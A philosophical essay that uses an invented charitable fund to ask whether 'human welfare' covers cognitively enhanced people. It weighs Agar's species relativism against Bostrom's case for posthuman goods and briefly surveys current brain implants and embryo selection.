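# What "human welfare" means once humans are cognitively enhanced

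## The question: who counts as human, and what counts as welfare

Charities, governments and moral philosophers commonly commit themselves to promoting human welfare. They rarely need to define the phrase, because everyone it might apply to has roughly the same kind of mind. Cognitive enhancement, the use of technology to improve mental capacities such as memory or reasoning, could give some people minds very unlike those of the people who made the commitment. It would then no longer be obvious who is human in the relevant sense, or what it would mean for enhanced people to fare well.

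An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A family sets up a fund whose charter contains one instruction, "promote human welfare", and dies out without leaving any commentary on it. Several generations later some people are still unmodified. Their mental capacities lie within the range found today without new technology, and they are "baseline humans" in what follows. Other people have enhanced their cognition. The trustees can afford one of three projects:

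- Option A gives baseline humans more of what they now value, such as better medical care and more time with their families.
- Option B gives enhanced people a good that baseline humans cannot experience.
- Option C pays for baseline humans to become enhanced, after which they will be glad of it.

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) illustrates option B with an imagined 170-year-old who listens to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". This person's friends speak a language that grew out of English and can express thoughts that no unaugmented human could think.

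The trustees can disagree about these options in several distinct ways. They may disagree about whom the commitment covers. A trustee who thinks the founders meant people like themselves will reject B, however good the music is. But two trustees who agree that the commitment covers enhanced people may still disagree about what welfare is, and therefore about whether the music does more for its listeners than medical care does for someone else.

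Option C also raises the question of who judges the results. Its recipients are baseline humans on the day they get the money, so they fall under the charter on almost any reading, but their standards may change along with their minds. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, points out that radically enhanced people might assess the results quite differently from us, since different experiences would have shaped their values. A recipient might dread the procedure beforehand and be grateful for it ever after, and the trustees would have to decide which verdict to go by. A theory of welfare does not automatically settle this. Someone can believe that friendship is good for people whatever they think of it, and still need to know whose opinion to trust about what enhancement does to friendship.

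### What counts as enhancement

Writers on the subject usually contrast enhancement with therapy. Blackford roughly defines enhancement as a technological intervention that increases a capacity that was not diseased, injured or otherwise impaired, whether or not the result lies within the normal range for the species. The same technology can therefore be therapy in one use and enhancement in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the example of surgery to strengthen an ankle, which is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one seeking a competitive edge. Some interventions do not fit neatly into either category. COVID-19 vaccines protect health by giving people an immunity that is not part of the normal human condition, and *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) classifies them as hybrid "therapeutic enhancements". The people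 in the charter case are clearly enhanced, so the exact boundary does not matter here.

Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed a rival, "welfarist" definition in 2011, under which an enhancement is any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in the relevant circumstances. On this account, duller hearing could be an enhancement for somebody who lives amid constant noise. This is a useful reminder that more capacity is not always better. But if option C counted as an enhancement, it would by definition raise its recipients' chance of a good life, and the trustees would be left to argue about whether the procedure was an enhancement. Hirsch (2025), in *Well-being and enhancement*, objects that what counts as an enhancement would then depend on which theory of well-being one adopts, and the proponents do not commit to one. The capacity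 definition leaves open whether an enhanced person is better off, which is what the trustees want to find out.

How far the capacity rises also matters. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose books Blackford discusses, favours what he calls moderate enhancement, which improves significant abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. His benchmarks for what is currently possible include Albert Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's sprinting. Blackford concedes that some cases are debatable, such as a runner who covers 100 metres in 9.2 seconds with the help of a drug, but a runner with the acceleration of a cheetah would clearly be radically enhanced.

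"Posthuman" sounds like the name of a new species, but Bostrom defines it by capacity. A posthuman is a being with at least one general central capacity greatly exceeding the maximum that any current human can attain without new technological means. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to remain fully healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as the appreciation of music or humour;
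- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

One capacity far beyond today's human maximum is enough to make someone posthuman, so a person with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for three centuries would qualify. Agar and Bostrom both measure from what humans can do now, so if everybody in some later century had a memory far beyond today's best, they would all be radically enhanced and posthuman, even though none of them would be unusual for their time.

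### Two senses of "human"

The charter's first word may not exclude such people, because "human" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses and warns against confusing them. In the biological sense, a human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. In the evaluative sense, used in "human rights", the word refers to whatever property gives a being certain moral rights and a particular kind of moral value. A culture of human tissue is human in the biological sense but has no human rights. It is also unclear whether a being must belong to the species to have them. Philosophers have proposed many natural qualities as the basis of moral rights, and none of these proposals depends on a biological label.

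A trustee who wants to exclude enhanced people will find little support in biology. The enhancements now under discussion would each raise a single capacity, and almost none is likely to create an immediate reproductive barrier. A woman with a vastly improved memory could still have children with an unenhanced man. Species also change with every birth and death, so "the human species as the founders knew it" describes a population that was already changing. Enhanced people therefore count as human on the biological reading, except in remote cases such as minds that have moved from their bodies to computers.

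The evaluative reading very likely includes them too, and perhaps the computer minds, but it has a drawback. The encyclopedia cites writers including Francis Fukuyama and Maxwell Mehlman for the worry that posthumans would unsettle the idea that being human is enough to have rights. If rights depend on capacities instead, infants and people with mental disabilities may lose their claim to them, and posthumans may demand wider freedoms in proportion to their greater powers. In the case of the fund, enhanced people might ask to become beneficiaries and then ask for a larger share.

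So neither sense limits the charter to baseline humans. "Baseline" refers to a range of capacities. A trustee who wants to read the charter that narrowly needs another argument, perhaps one based on what the founders had in mind or on a view about what is good for creatures like them.

### Four theories of welfare

Welfare, which philosophers also call "well-being", is how well a life goes *for* the one living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Welfare is separate from moral status. Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status, then asks whose lives would go better. We can ask the same about two people today without ranking their moral status.

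In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard, then argues against it. Perfectionism is usually classed as an objective-list theory, but it needs separate treatment here because it ties welfare to human nature.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They would call an enhanced person better off if the enhancement improved that balance, but would not count a sharper mind as a benefit in itself. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. John Stuart Mill added quality, and proposed that people who have experienced two pleasures are the competent judges of which is higher. In the charter case, only the enhanced can hear the music, so Mill's test would let them decide about option B.

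Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually fulfilled. The view therefore appeals to people who would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a flawless illusion of, say, writing a great novel. A desire theorist would judge an enhanced person's life by whether that person gets what he or she wants, and must then decide how to treat wants that the enhancement itself produced. One stock case gives a reason to distrust such wants. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the user promptly satisfies. A simple count of satisfied desires makes this a benefit, but few people can believe that it is one. Option C would invite the same suspicion if it worked by planting new wants and then meeting them. Another stock case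 gives a reason to distrust the wants a person has without enhancement. An orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age is offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, and he stays because he has no conception of either life. His present preference seems a poor guide to what would be best for him, and a baseline human who turns down enhancement may be in the same position.

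Objective-list theorists hold that some things other than pleasant experiences and satisfied desires are good for people. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives knowledge of important matters and friendship as examples. An objective-list theorist would check how much of each listed good an enhanced person has, and might well find more knowledge and fewer old friends. Bostrom's imagined subject, for example, drifts away from the football talk at the pub early in the process. Critics call these theories elitist because they allow that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Enhancement also makes the list harder to compile. Theorists choose its items by reflective judgement, and if the good in option B belongs on it, no baseline human could have known to include it.

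Perfectionists, following Aristotle, say an item belongs on the list because it perfects human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of that nature, knowledge is good for humans. A perfectionist could say either that human nature has reached a higher level of development in an enhanced person or that the person now has a different nature, with a different good, and the basic theory gives no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

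For baseline humans, the choice of theory often makes little practical difference. According to Hirsch, Savulescu and his co-authors expect the main theories to overlap much of the time on what contributes to well-being, even where they differ on why. Dinner with friends, for example, is pleasant and wanted, it involves friendship, and humans are sociable animals. The trustees could choose option A without first choosing a theory, but the theories' implications begin to differ for options B and C.

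### How far the technology has come

No technology available in 2026 comes close to producing the population in the charter case. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn neural activity into commands for a machine, remain experimental and mainly therapeutic. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test for which people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible. More than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* collects company figures from January 2026, which show several participants controlling a computer at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął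 nią sterować* (2026) describes a prototype with which one participant has used the implant to give tasks to an AI agent. Embryo selection aims more directly at intelligence. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* covers Nucleus Genomics, which sells predictions of IQ among other traits. The likely gains are small. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento* (2026) cites a 2019 estimate of about three IQ points when parents can choose among ten embryos, and many couples have only two or three. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from a newer predictor, made by the company Herasight, at six to nine points. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine opposes selection for such traits, and its *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) calls the underlying technique unproven even for disease.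 Selection also does not raise anybody's capacities, since it only determines which embryo becomes a person. AI as an aid to thought is harder to classify. Erler and Müller call it "intellectual augmentation" and count it as enhancement only where it alters the person's own functioning. Using a calculator does not make a person better at mathematics, and the same may be true of using a far more capable machine.

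### Three answers

Philosophers have worked out three positions on what a commitment like the fund's should come to mean. The first is that it covers humans as they now are, with welfare judged by present-day human standards. Agar's species relativism, the thesis that what members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another, supports this position. The second is that the commitment extends to enhanced people and their descendants, whose new goods count as welfare like any others. This position draws on Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman. The third leaves the content of welfare to whatever later and wiser minds would endorse.

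These positions match options A, B and C only loosely. A trustee who judges by present-day standards could still fund option C if the enhancement were moderate and the recipients already wanted it. A trustee who defers to wiser minds might find that those minds recommend option A.

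## The view that present-day human standards should govern

A trustee who reads the charter by the standards of present-day humans can accept that enhanced people are human and that their music is wonderful to them. But she argues that the trustees need some standard of a good life to call any project a benefit, and that the founders had only the standard that grew out of lives like their own. She would have to replace a standard she understands with one she does not in order to judge options B and C differently, and she sees no reason to do so.

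Nicholas Agar's two books on radical enhancement develop this thought. In the first, *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends species relativism, though he is not a cultural relativist. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he wrote that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee. His own values would still make it a mistake for him to become either.

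### Agar's argument step by step

The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Humans should pursue activities and policies that promote or honour their values, and should not pursue those that fail to.
2. Experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
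3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species.
4. So radical enhancement may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

Danaher added step 1 himself, on the assumption that Agar relies on something like it.

Agar's argument starts from what radical enhancement *may* do and flatly concludes that we should not pursue it. He justifies this step with a precautionary principle, which holds that if an action carries even a small chance of a very bad outcome, its advocates must show that the outcome will not happen. Danaher has no serious objection to the principle, but he points out, following the philosopher Neil Manson, that it is only a template. Anyone who uses it has to say which outcomes are bad enough, how strong the evidence linking them to the action must be, and what precaution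 to take. In Danaher's view, Agar does not specify these things when he introduces the argument.

Step 3 is doubtful too, since Agar defines a species by who breeds with whom, and most enhancements would not change that. Blackford thinks this does little harm to Agar's argument. Agar's specific worries, such as that very long-lived people would care less for their present loved ones, would stand even if everyone still belonged to one species.

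The gap between steps 4 and 5 is more serious. Bats presumably get something out of echolocation that has no value for humans, and no human is worse off for it. Radical enhancement conflicts with human values only if it destroys or displaces something that humans value. In his second book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar tries to show that it would.

### Goods that depend on human limits

The second book contrasts two ways of measuring what an enhancement is worth to the person who has it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) explains both with numerical examples. Under the objective ideal, the value rises with the capacity. Returns may diminish, so that the first 400 extra years of life count for more than the next 400, but extra capacity never makes the person worse off. Under the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards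 of evaluation, the value can peak and then fall. An extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, but an extra 500 might make it worse. Agar regards both ideals as legitimate and does not claim that every capacity has such a peak. He thinks advocates of enhancement tend to forget the anthropocentric ideal.

To explain why value might fall, he borrows Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. Prize money is external to chess because other activities could also produce it, while the planning and careful thought a player experiences are internal because playing chess consists of them. A radically enhanced player might win more prizes but lose the internal goods that human players now enjoy.

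Agar's evidence comes largely from sport and games. When Haile Gebrselassie won the 2008 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, people argued about whether anyone would break two hours. Agar expects much less interest in runners with tiny robots in their blood, who could sprint for fifteen minutes or more and would need a race of perhaps 262 miles to challenge them. He also discusses Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. No spectator can imagine doing that, but a modest player can follow Kasparov's thinking by reading his notes. Agar calls such accurate imagining "veridical engagement", and he argues that superhuman feats lack intrinsic value for us now because we cannot engage with them in this way. He allows that they might thrill us if we became superhuman.

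Danaher objects, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), that this argument explains what excites people but not what they ought to value. He also finds the superhuman marathon easy enough to imagine, since he can picture sprinting and can picture running for a very long time. The first objection seems right, because whether a game is fun to watch has little to do with whether it is good to play.

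In his letter to Danaher, Agar makes a better argument, about the participants. Many of the experiences that matter most to us, he writes, assume human-level capacities. We care about Jane Austen's fiction because of what it tells us about human beings, and we care about the distinctively human ways we relate to our families. Someone with a vastly greater mind might outgrow both. This argument depends on a prediction about what enhanced people would stop caring about, not on what spectators can imagine. Danaher had asked whether a gradual transition would avoid the problem, and Agar answered that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. The comparison shows that a slow change can still be bad, but whether slow enhancement would be bad depends on how much the person would lose.

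Some of the external goods that radical enhancement could bring look too important to forgo. A radically enhanced researcher might cure cancer, and it would seem perverse to give up the cure to protect the internal goods of chess. Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, reports Agar's reply that people can get such results from machines, including artificial intelligence, without rebuilding themselves. A pharaoh who wants a pyramid would do better to invest in machines that cut and haul stone than in stronger workers, because engineers find it much harder to make a device that works inside a living body. Some philosophers, notably Andy Clark, hold that the tools we think with are already part of our minds, which would blur the line between enhancing ourselves and using machines. Agar can accept this as a claim about psychology and still say that changes inside the head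 put internal goods at risk in a way that a calculator does not.

Danaher presents the choice as a decision tree. People who enhance radically lose their present internal goods whether or not they find the cure. People who enhance moderately keep those goods either way, and if Agar is right about machines, they are also more likely to get the cure. Moderate enhancement then looks like the better bet, even without exact probabilities. The tree omits any new internal goods that radical enhancement might create, and Danaher suggests sticking with what we know because those goods are entirely unknown at present. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing today, but weaker advice for the fund's trustees, who live among enhanced people and can ask them about those goods.

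Agar supports moderate enhancement, which might include genetic modification that gave someone the prowess of a current elite athlete. He also supports technologies that prevent dementia. According to a review of the 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he rejects enhancements such as the ability to run a marathon in fifteen minutes or an intellect a thousand times faster and more creative than any human's. But he would accept posthuman children if there were no other way to avoid the apocalypse, and he grants that people may reasonably take a grave risk to escape a greater one, as a driver might jump from a car heading for a cliff. In his letter, he adds that his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. He opposes it in his books for other reasons, including a prediction that people who no longer aged would become terrified of accidents.

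### Whether human values favour human limits

All of this assumes that there are human standards to apply, and Blackford doubts that there are many. People throughout history have valued the security of their societies, loved their kin and felt some empathy for outsiders. Beyond this minimum, he finds that values vary widely and that some conflicts between them look permanent. He thinks Agar would have a stronger argument if he appealed only to values he shares with his readers. The minimum is still of some use to the fund, because it clearly covers option A's medical care and time with family, but it is too short to rule out options B and C.

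A longer list might even count against Agar. Blackford suggests that it could include complexity of experience, the ability to act on the world, and a dislike of present human limitations. People can hold human values without valuing being human. Agar concedes that longer lives and greater powers are "certainly the objects of human desires", but he replies that enhancing ourselves to get them might promote some human values while undermining others, so we have to ask what we would lose along with our humanity. This is a fair reply, since most people have some desire that would ruin the rest of their lives if they satisfied it completely. But it makes the argument one about trade-offs, which people weigh differently.

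Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, therefore restates the argument without appealing to species. He imagines a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is well within the human range, yet she may have good reason to resist the change. Agar's favourite example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens turn people into contented "pod people" without emotions. Agar says that becoming one would be a mistake for a human, however glad he would be afterwards. Davies replies that it might not be so bad for someone who is deeply troubled by his emotions and longs to be rid of them. This version of the argument depends on how important a value is to the person who holds it. A trustee who accepts this version would have to ask each recipient what he or she cares about instead of relying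 on a general list of human goods.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Blackford quotes, questions whether human nature can supply the standard. We seem able to judge that our nature contains a mix of good and bad, so Buchanan argues that the standard behind that judgement seems to be "somewhat independent" of how we conceive of human nature. He sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if we can do it without imperilling the good ones. A tendency to violent aggression is an obvious candidate. Agar need not dispute any of this, because people can criticise human nature by human standards. His best reply is that radical enhancement may fail Buchanan's condition, because goods such as absorption in a difficult game or love between equals may depend on the limits it would remove. Buchanan's argument does defeat the cruder view that a trait deserves protection merely because humans have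 it.

Samuel Scheffler holds that we should embrace our mortality, and on a moderate reading he means that a life without end would not be a human life. In an exchange with him about death, Niko Kolodny asked why we should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human". Agar could answer that "merely" presupposes a scale on which human lives rank low, and that he recognises no such scale. Few people feel confined by their inability to enjoy what chimpanzees enjoy. This reply works against someone who thinks that everybody *ought* to feel confined, but not against a person who already does, because that person's present values favour the change. In his letter, Agar claims only that radical enhancement would be irrational for "the vast majority of us", which leaves room for people like this.

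### Existing value, loyalty and the human essence

Other philosophers give reasons to preserve human life as it is now that do not depend on Agar's relativism. G. A. Cohen argued for a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He thought we have reason not to destroy a beautiful statue, even to make a better one, because we should cherish the statue for its own nature and history as well as for how much beauty it contains. Cohen allowed that enough added value could outweigh this bias, and he accepted that people would disagree about how much is enough.

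Davies finds the idea most convincing for personal relationships, since someone who would drop a friend for a wittier one is not much of a friend. Agar predicts that radical cognitive enhancement would damage such relationships. If only one partner enhanced, the couple would resemble an adult and a child, and if both did, their interests would probably diverge. Davies doubts both predictions. A woman who outgrows Bach will probably still love music, and so may her partner. Highly intelligent people can enjoy simple activities, and many relationships keep their value through one partner's progressive dementia. Davies concludes that the argument should make many people hesitate, though not everyone and not in every case. For the fund, Cohen's bias counts mainly against option C, which could change existing relationships, whereas option B adds something new to the lives of people already enhanced.

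Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" bears more directly on whom the trustees should favour. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains that Williams denies there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings are important or unimportant. They matter more to us, and he thinks this is reason enough to favour them. Some critics would rather base moral concern on properties such as rationality. Williams asks why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human can count for the same reason. He then imagines wiser and better aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Loyalty to our species would give us an intelligible reason to resist them, much as people have reason to defend their culture against assimilation.

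Julian Savulescu objects that racists could appeal to race in the same way. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work. Racists tend either to discriminate without giving reasons or to offer bad ones, such as false claims about intelligence, while most people treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support. Williams admits that this difference does not prove the attitude innocent. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, raises the remaining question of how to tell acceptable loyalties from unacceptable ones.

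Agar's own answer, reported in *Book review* (Bronstein, 2010), is that racism and sexism harm existing individuals, whereas a preference against bringing posthumans into existence is a "mere existential prejudice" about beings who are still theoretical. This difference matters for people deciding today, but it disappears in the charter case, where enhanced people are alive and can ask why they should receive less. Loyalty to the species would not exclude them anyway, because nearly all of them belong to it. Williams can therefore help a trustee who wants to judge from a human point of view, but he gives her no reason to favour baseline humans over enhanced ones.

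Hans Jonas treated the continuation of human life as a duty. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics treated the human condition as fixed and the human good as easy to determine from it. The founders of the fund evidently assumed the same when they wrote a charter of three words. Jonas thought that modern technology had undermined these assumptions, and he responded with a new version of Kant's categorical imperative. As worded in The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), it requires people to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas wanted more than survival, and Oliveira (2025) quotes his concern for the "image of man" and the integrity of the human essence, and extends it to humanity's genetic heritage. Jonas's publisher, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*,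 describes the foundation of this ethics as metaphysical and secular.

Buchanan's objection applies to Jonas as well, since a human essence might include features that we would be better off without. Jonas's imperative is also less restrictive than it sounds, because genuine human life continues if baseline humans can go on living it beside enhanced neighbours. On that reading, the trustees would have to keep such lives possible and could not support a version of option C that transformed everybody, but they could still pay to enhance some people.

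The Catholic Church has taken a related position on religious grounds. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) responds in paragraphs 118 to 121 to the transhumanist ideal of overcoming every limit. At its official presentation, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) said that gratitude for the medical care that new technologies make possible is "beyond question". He objected to the "mystique" that makes the removal of all limits an ultimate ideal, and said that the human person has a spiritual dimension, created directly by God, which no technological system can reproduce. Agar would also welcome the medical care and reject the ideal, but his limits hold only relative to what humans value, while the cardinal's claim about the person would be true of enhanced people too. Moderate enhancement falls somewhere in the wide space between medical care and the removal of every limit.

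### What the fund should do

A trustee who holds this view would spend first on option A. Agar also gives her a reason to put unenhanced people first. According to Bronstein, he fears that the gap in ability between posthumans and humans might come to resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which would make moral reciprocity impossible and allow unenhanced people to be used as mere means. Bronstein adds that the world's poor would have no access to enhancement, and so no choice about it. The trustee could pay for option C when the enhancement is moderate and the recipients already want it. She would fund radical enhancement only to avert something worse. The prospect of the recipients' later gratitude would not change her mind, since Agar holds that people may reject the authority of a future judge whose values differ so much from their own.

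Option B is harder for the trustee to defend than it looks, because species relativism is a thesis about what has value *for* members of a group. If baseline humans properly value Mozart, enhanced people may just as properly value their own music, and by their standards it does them good. The thesis explains why a baseline human need not want that music for herself, but it doesn't show that enhanced listeners gain nothing from it. To refuse them the money, the trustee needs a separate argument that "welfare" in the charter means the kinds of good its founders could recognise.

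She would still owe enhanced people a good deal. Agar's relativism allows for experiences that different species share, such as pain, and enhanced people presumably also fall ill and need safety. The fund should help them with these on the same terms as anyone else. Cohen's bias also applies to them, because their friendships and projects now exist, and a programme to make them ordinary again against their will would destroy something of value. Agar accepts that his worry about people losing their earlier commitments does not apply to children born enhanced.

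One of Agar's arguments would give enhanced people more than equal treatment. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks radical cognitive enhancement would probably create "post-persons", whose moral status would exceed that of ordinary persons. If rescuers could save only one of them from a fire, they would have to save the post-person, just as they would now save a person before a cat. Agar offers this as a reason not to create post-persons, but once they exist, the same reasoning would give them first claim on the fund. The reviewer replies that post-persons might have better moral judgement than we do and treat ordinary humans more considerately than humans treat animals, but that would not settle who has the stronger claim to the money. The trustee can avoid the problem by assuming, with Bostrom, that enhanced and unenhanced people have the same moral status.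 She would then fund the same medical care for enhanced people as for everyone else, but would not pay for their music.

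## The view that the commitment covers enhanced people and their descendants

Another trustee thinks that anyone who refuses to pay for the music misunderstands what it is to care about people. Parents who love a baby also care about the adult it will become, and they keep caring when that adult takes up things no baby could enjoy. He argues that if the founders cared about people in this way, their concern should extend to those people and their descendants however they change.

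His view has some historical support. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, remarks that we might already look "posthuman" to a hunter-gatherer, since we read and write, live in cities and have three times the life expectancy of people in the Pleistocene. Suppose a band of hunter-gatherers had left a fund for human welfare. Few of us would say that it couldn't pay for libraries just because its founders had never seen a book. One weakness of the comparison is that a hunter-gatherer's child who grew up in a modern city would learn to read like anyone else, so the founders lacked books but not the capacity to enjoy them. The baby is a closer parallel, because it cannot yet fall in love or do algebra. But babies normally develop those capacities as they grow up, while nobody would develop the capacity to appreciate posthuman music without technology.

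### Two claims about posthuman lives

In his 2008 paper, Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that most people alive now could benefit from taking on some posthuman way of being. Both claims are cautious. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, and that some individuals would not benefit. He also sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so the trustees could accept everything he says and still have good reasons to spend the money on something else.

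Bostrom needs both claims because some critics say that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones. Others, including Agar, say that such lives might be excellent for those who live them but that we could not benefit from becoming posthuman. Bostrom illustrates the difference with Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own by every standard he accepts. It does not follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. Option B requires only that posthuman lives can be good, since its recipients are already enhanced. Option C also requires that baseline humans can benefit from the change.

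Bostrom argues that posthuman lives could be good by looking at the people best placed to judge the top of the present human range. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that some people use the first question to show that they have come to terms with death. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. His evidence about cognition is thinner. He has noticed that musically gifted people are keener than others to develop their gift, and he guesses that this would hold even in solitary confinement, where they could impress nobody. He concedes that they may have started out with a stronger desire to develop it. All of this evidence comes from people within the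 human range, so the value of a capacity could still peak somewhere above it, as Agar thinks it may.

Bostrom also compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so much land probably holds something of enormous value. Similarly, posthumans could live so many more kinds of life than we can that some of those lives are probably very good. Some are probably terrible too, so the comparison supports sending out scouts much better than it supports moving the whole tribe.

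### Values that people may have without knowing it

Even if posthuman lives can be good, Agar can ask why that should matter to a baseline human with human values. Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, under which some posthuman goods may already be human values. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) proposes that something is a value exactly when we are disposed to value it in ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal conditions are full imaginative acquaintance with it. Desiring something is not enough, because a smoker may desire a cigarette and wish that he didn't, in which case he does not value smoking.

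Bostrom applied the theory to enhancement in one of two letters from Hughes and Bostrom (2007), in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Something is a value for a person if she would desire to desire it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking about it.
2. She can have this disposition now without knowing it, because she has never encountered the thing.
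3. Perfect acquaintance with some goods may require posthuman capacities.
4. If she would desire to desire such a good under those conditions, it is already one of her values.
5. So her present values may give her a reason to acquire posthuman capacities.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) borrows Agar's example of a music lover who cannot yet appreciate Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may still be among his values if he would enjoy it once he knew it. This argument relies on what the person himself would want, which makes it a simple version of the full-information accounts of the good that some philosophers use to let wiser minds decide what welfare is. It does not require anyone to obey posthumans. Hughes and Bostrom's letters include Bostrom's warning that a posthuman judge might be both brilliant and morally corrupt.

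But the argument shows only that some posthuman goods may pass the test. Nobody can yet say which would, and Bostrom admits that possibly none would. Even if everyone alive judged it desirable to become posthuman, they could change their minds if they were better informed. A value that did pass could also be outweighed by the person's other values.

Agar objects that a posthuman with a dog's sense of smell might take a refined pleasure in the scent of excrement, and that we have no reason to count that pleasure among our values or to equip our children to enjoy it. Vaccari reports Agar's further complaint that the test could remove values as well as add them, since a person who knew everything might stop caring about things she now loves. Bostrom can accept the first objection, because he never said that whatever a posthuman enjoys is good for us. Lewis's double desire also helps him, because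 someone might be certain that she would enjoy the smell if she had a dog's nose and still not want to become a person who wants it. The complaint about lost values is harder to answer, because a test strict enough to reveal new values might well overturn some old ones.

Step 3 has another difficulty. A music lover can get to know the Mass by spending some evenings with it. To get to know posthuman music, she might need a new auditory system and emotions that no human has had, and the verdict might then come from a different mind. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses a general form of this problem, in which testing for a disposition creates it. In the stock example, a device makes a dead wire live whenever something touches it, so anyone who touches the wire gets a shock even though it was dead beforehand. If the enhancement installs a taste for the music, the recipient's later delight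 is no evidence of what she valued before.

The argument therefore works only where her present dispositions explain the later desire. She might love intricate music now, keep running out of pieces that satisfy her, and find more of what she was looking for in the new music. That is different from a craving a surgeon has implanted. The two cases will often be hard to tell apart, and Lewis's theory provides no way to do so. Lewis wrote that his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but that it "comes too close for comfort". He also left open how many people share a given set of dispositions. In the limiting case, as Nolan notes, somebody who calls a thing valuable speaks only for himself. Two baseline humans could therefore get different answers about the same music, and the trustees would have to consider them separately.

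Bostrom's argument is stronger when he starts from values that people can already state. Agar had accepted the elimination of horrible diseases as a universal value. In his letter, Bostrom replies that avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy, and estimates that if lethal diseases vanished and other causes of death stayed constant, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years (Hughes and Bostrom print this letter in full). The goal is an ordinary human one, though the result is a posthuman healthspan. Similar arguments apply to cognition, since many people want to understand things that are too complicated for them, but these arguments do not extend as far as the music in option B.

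### Whether the person would survive the change

A good life for the enhanced person benefits the baseline human only if something important connects the two. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, goals, skills and personality, so the man who then composed the symphonies would not be Bloggs. But Bostrom points out that someone can gain capacities without losing these.

He says identity is safest when the change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones, comes gradually, and fits the story the person tells about her own life. It is also safer if she freely and competently chooses each step, can still use her old capacities from time to time, and keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships. He thinks a process could meet only some of these conditions and still preserve enough of her identity. He says we should not demand more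 of enhancement than we do of migration, a change of career or a religious conversion.

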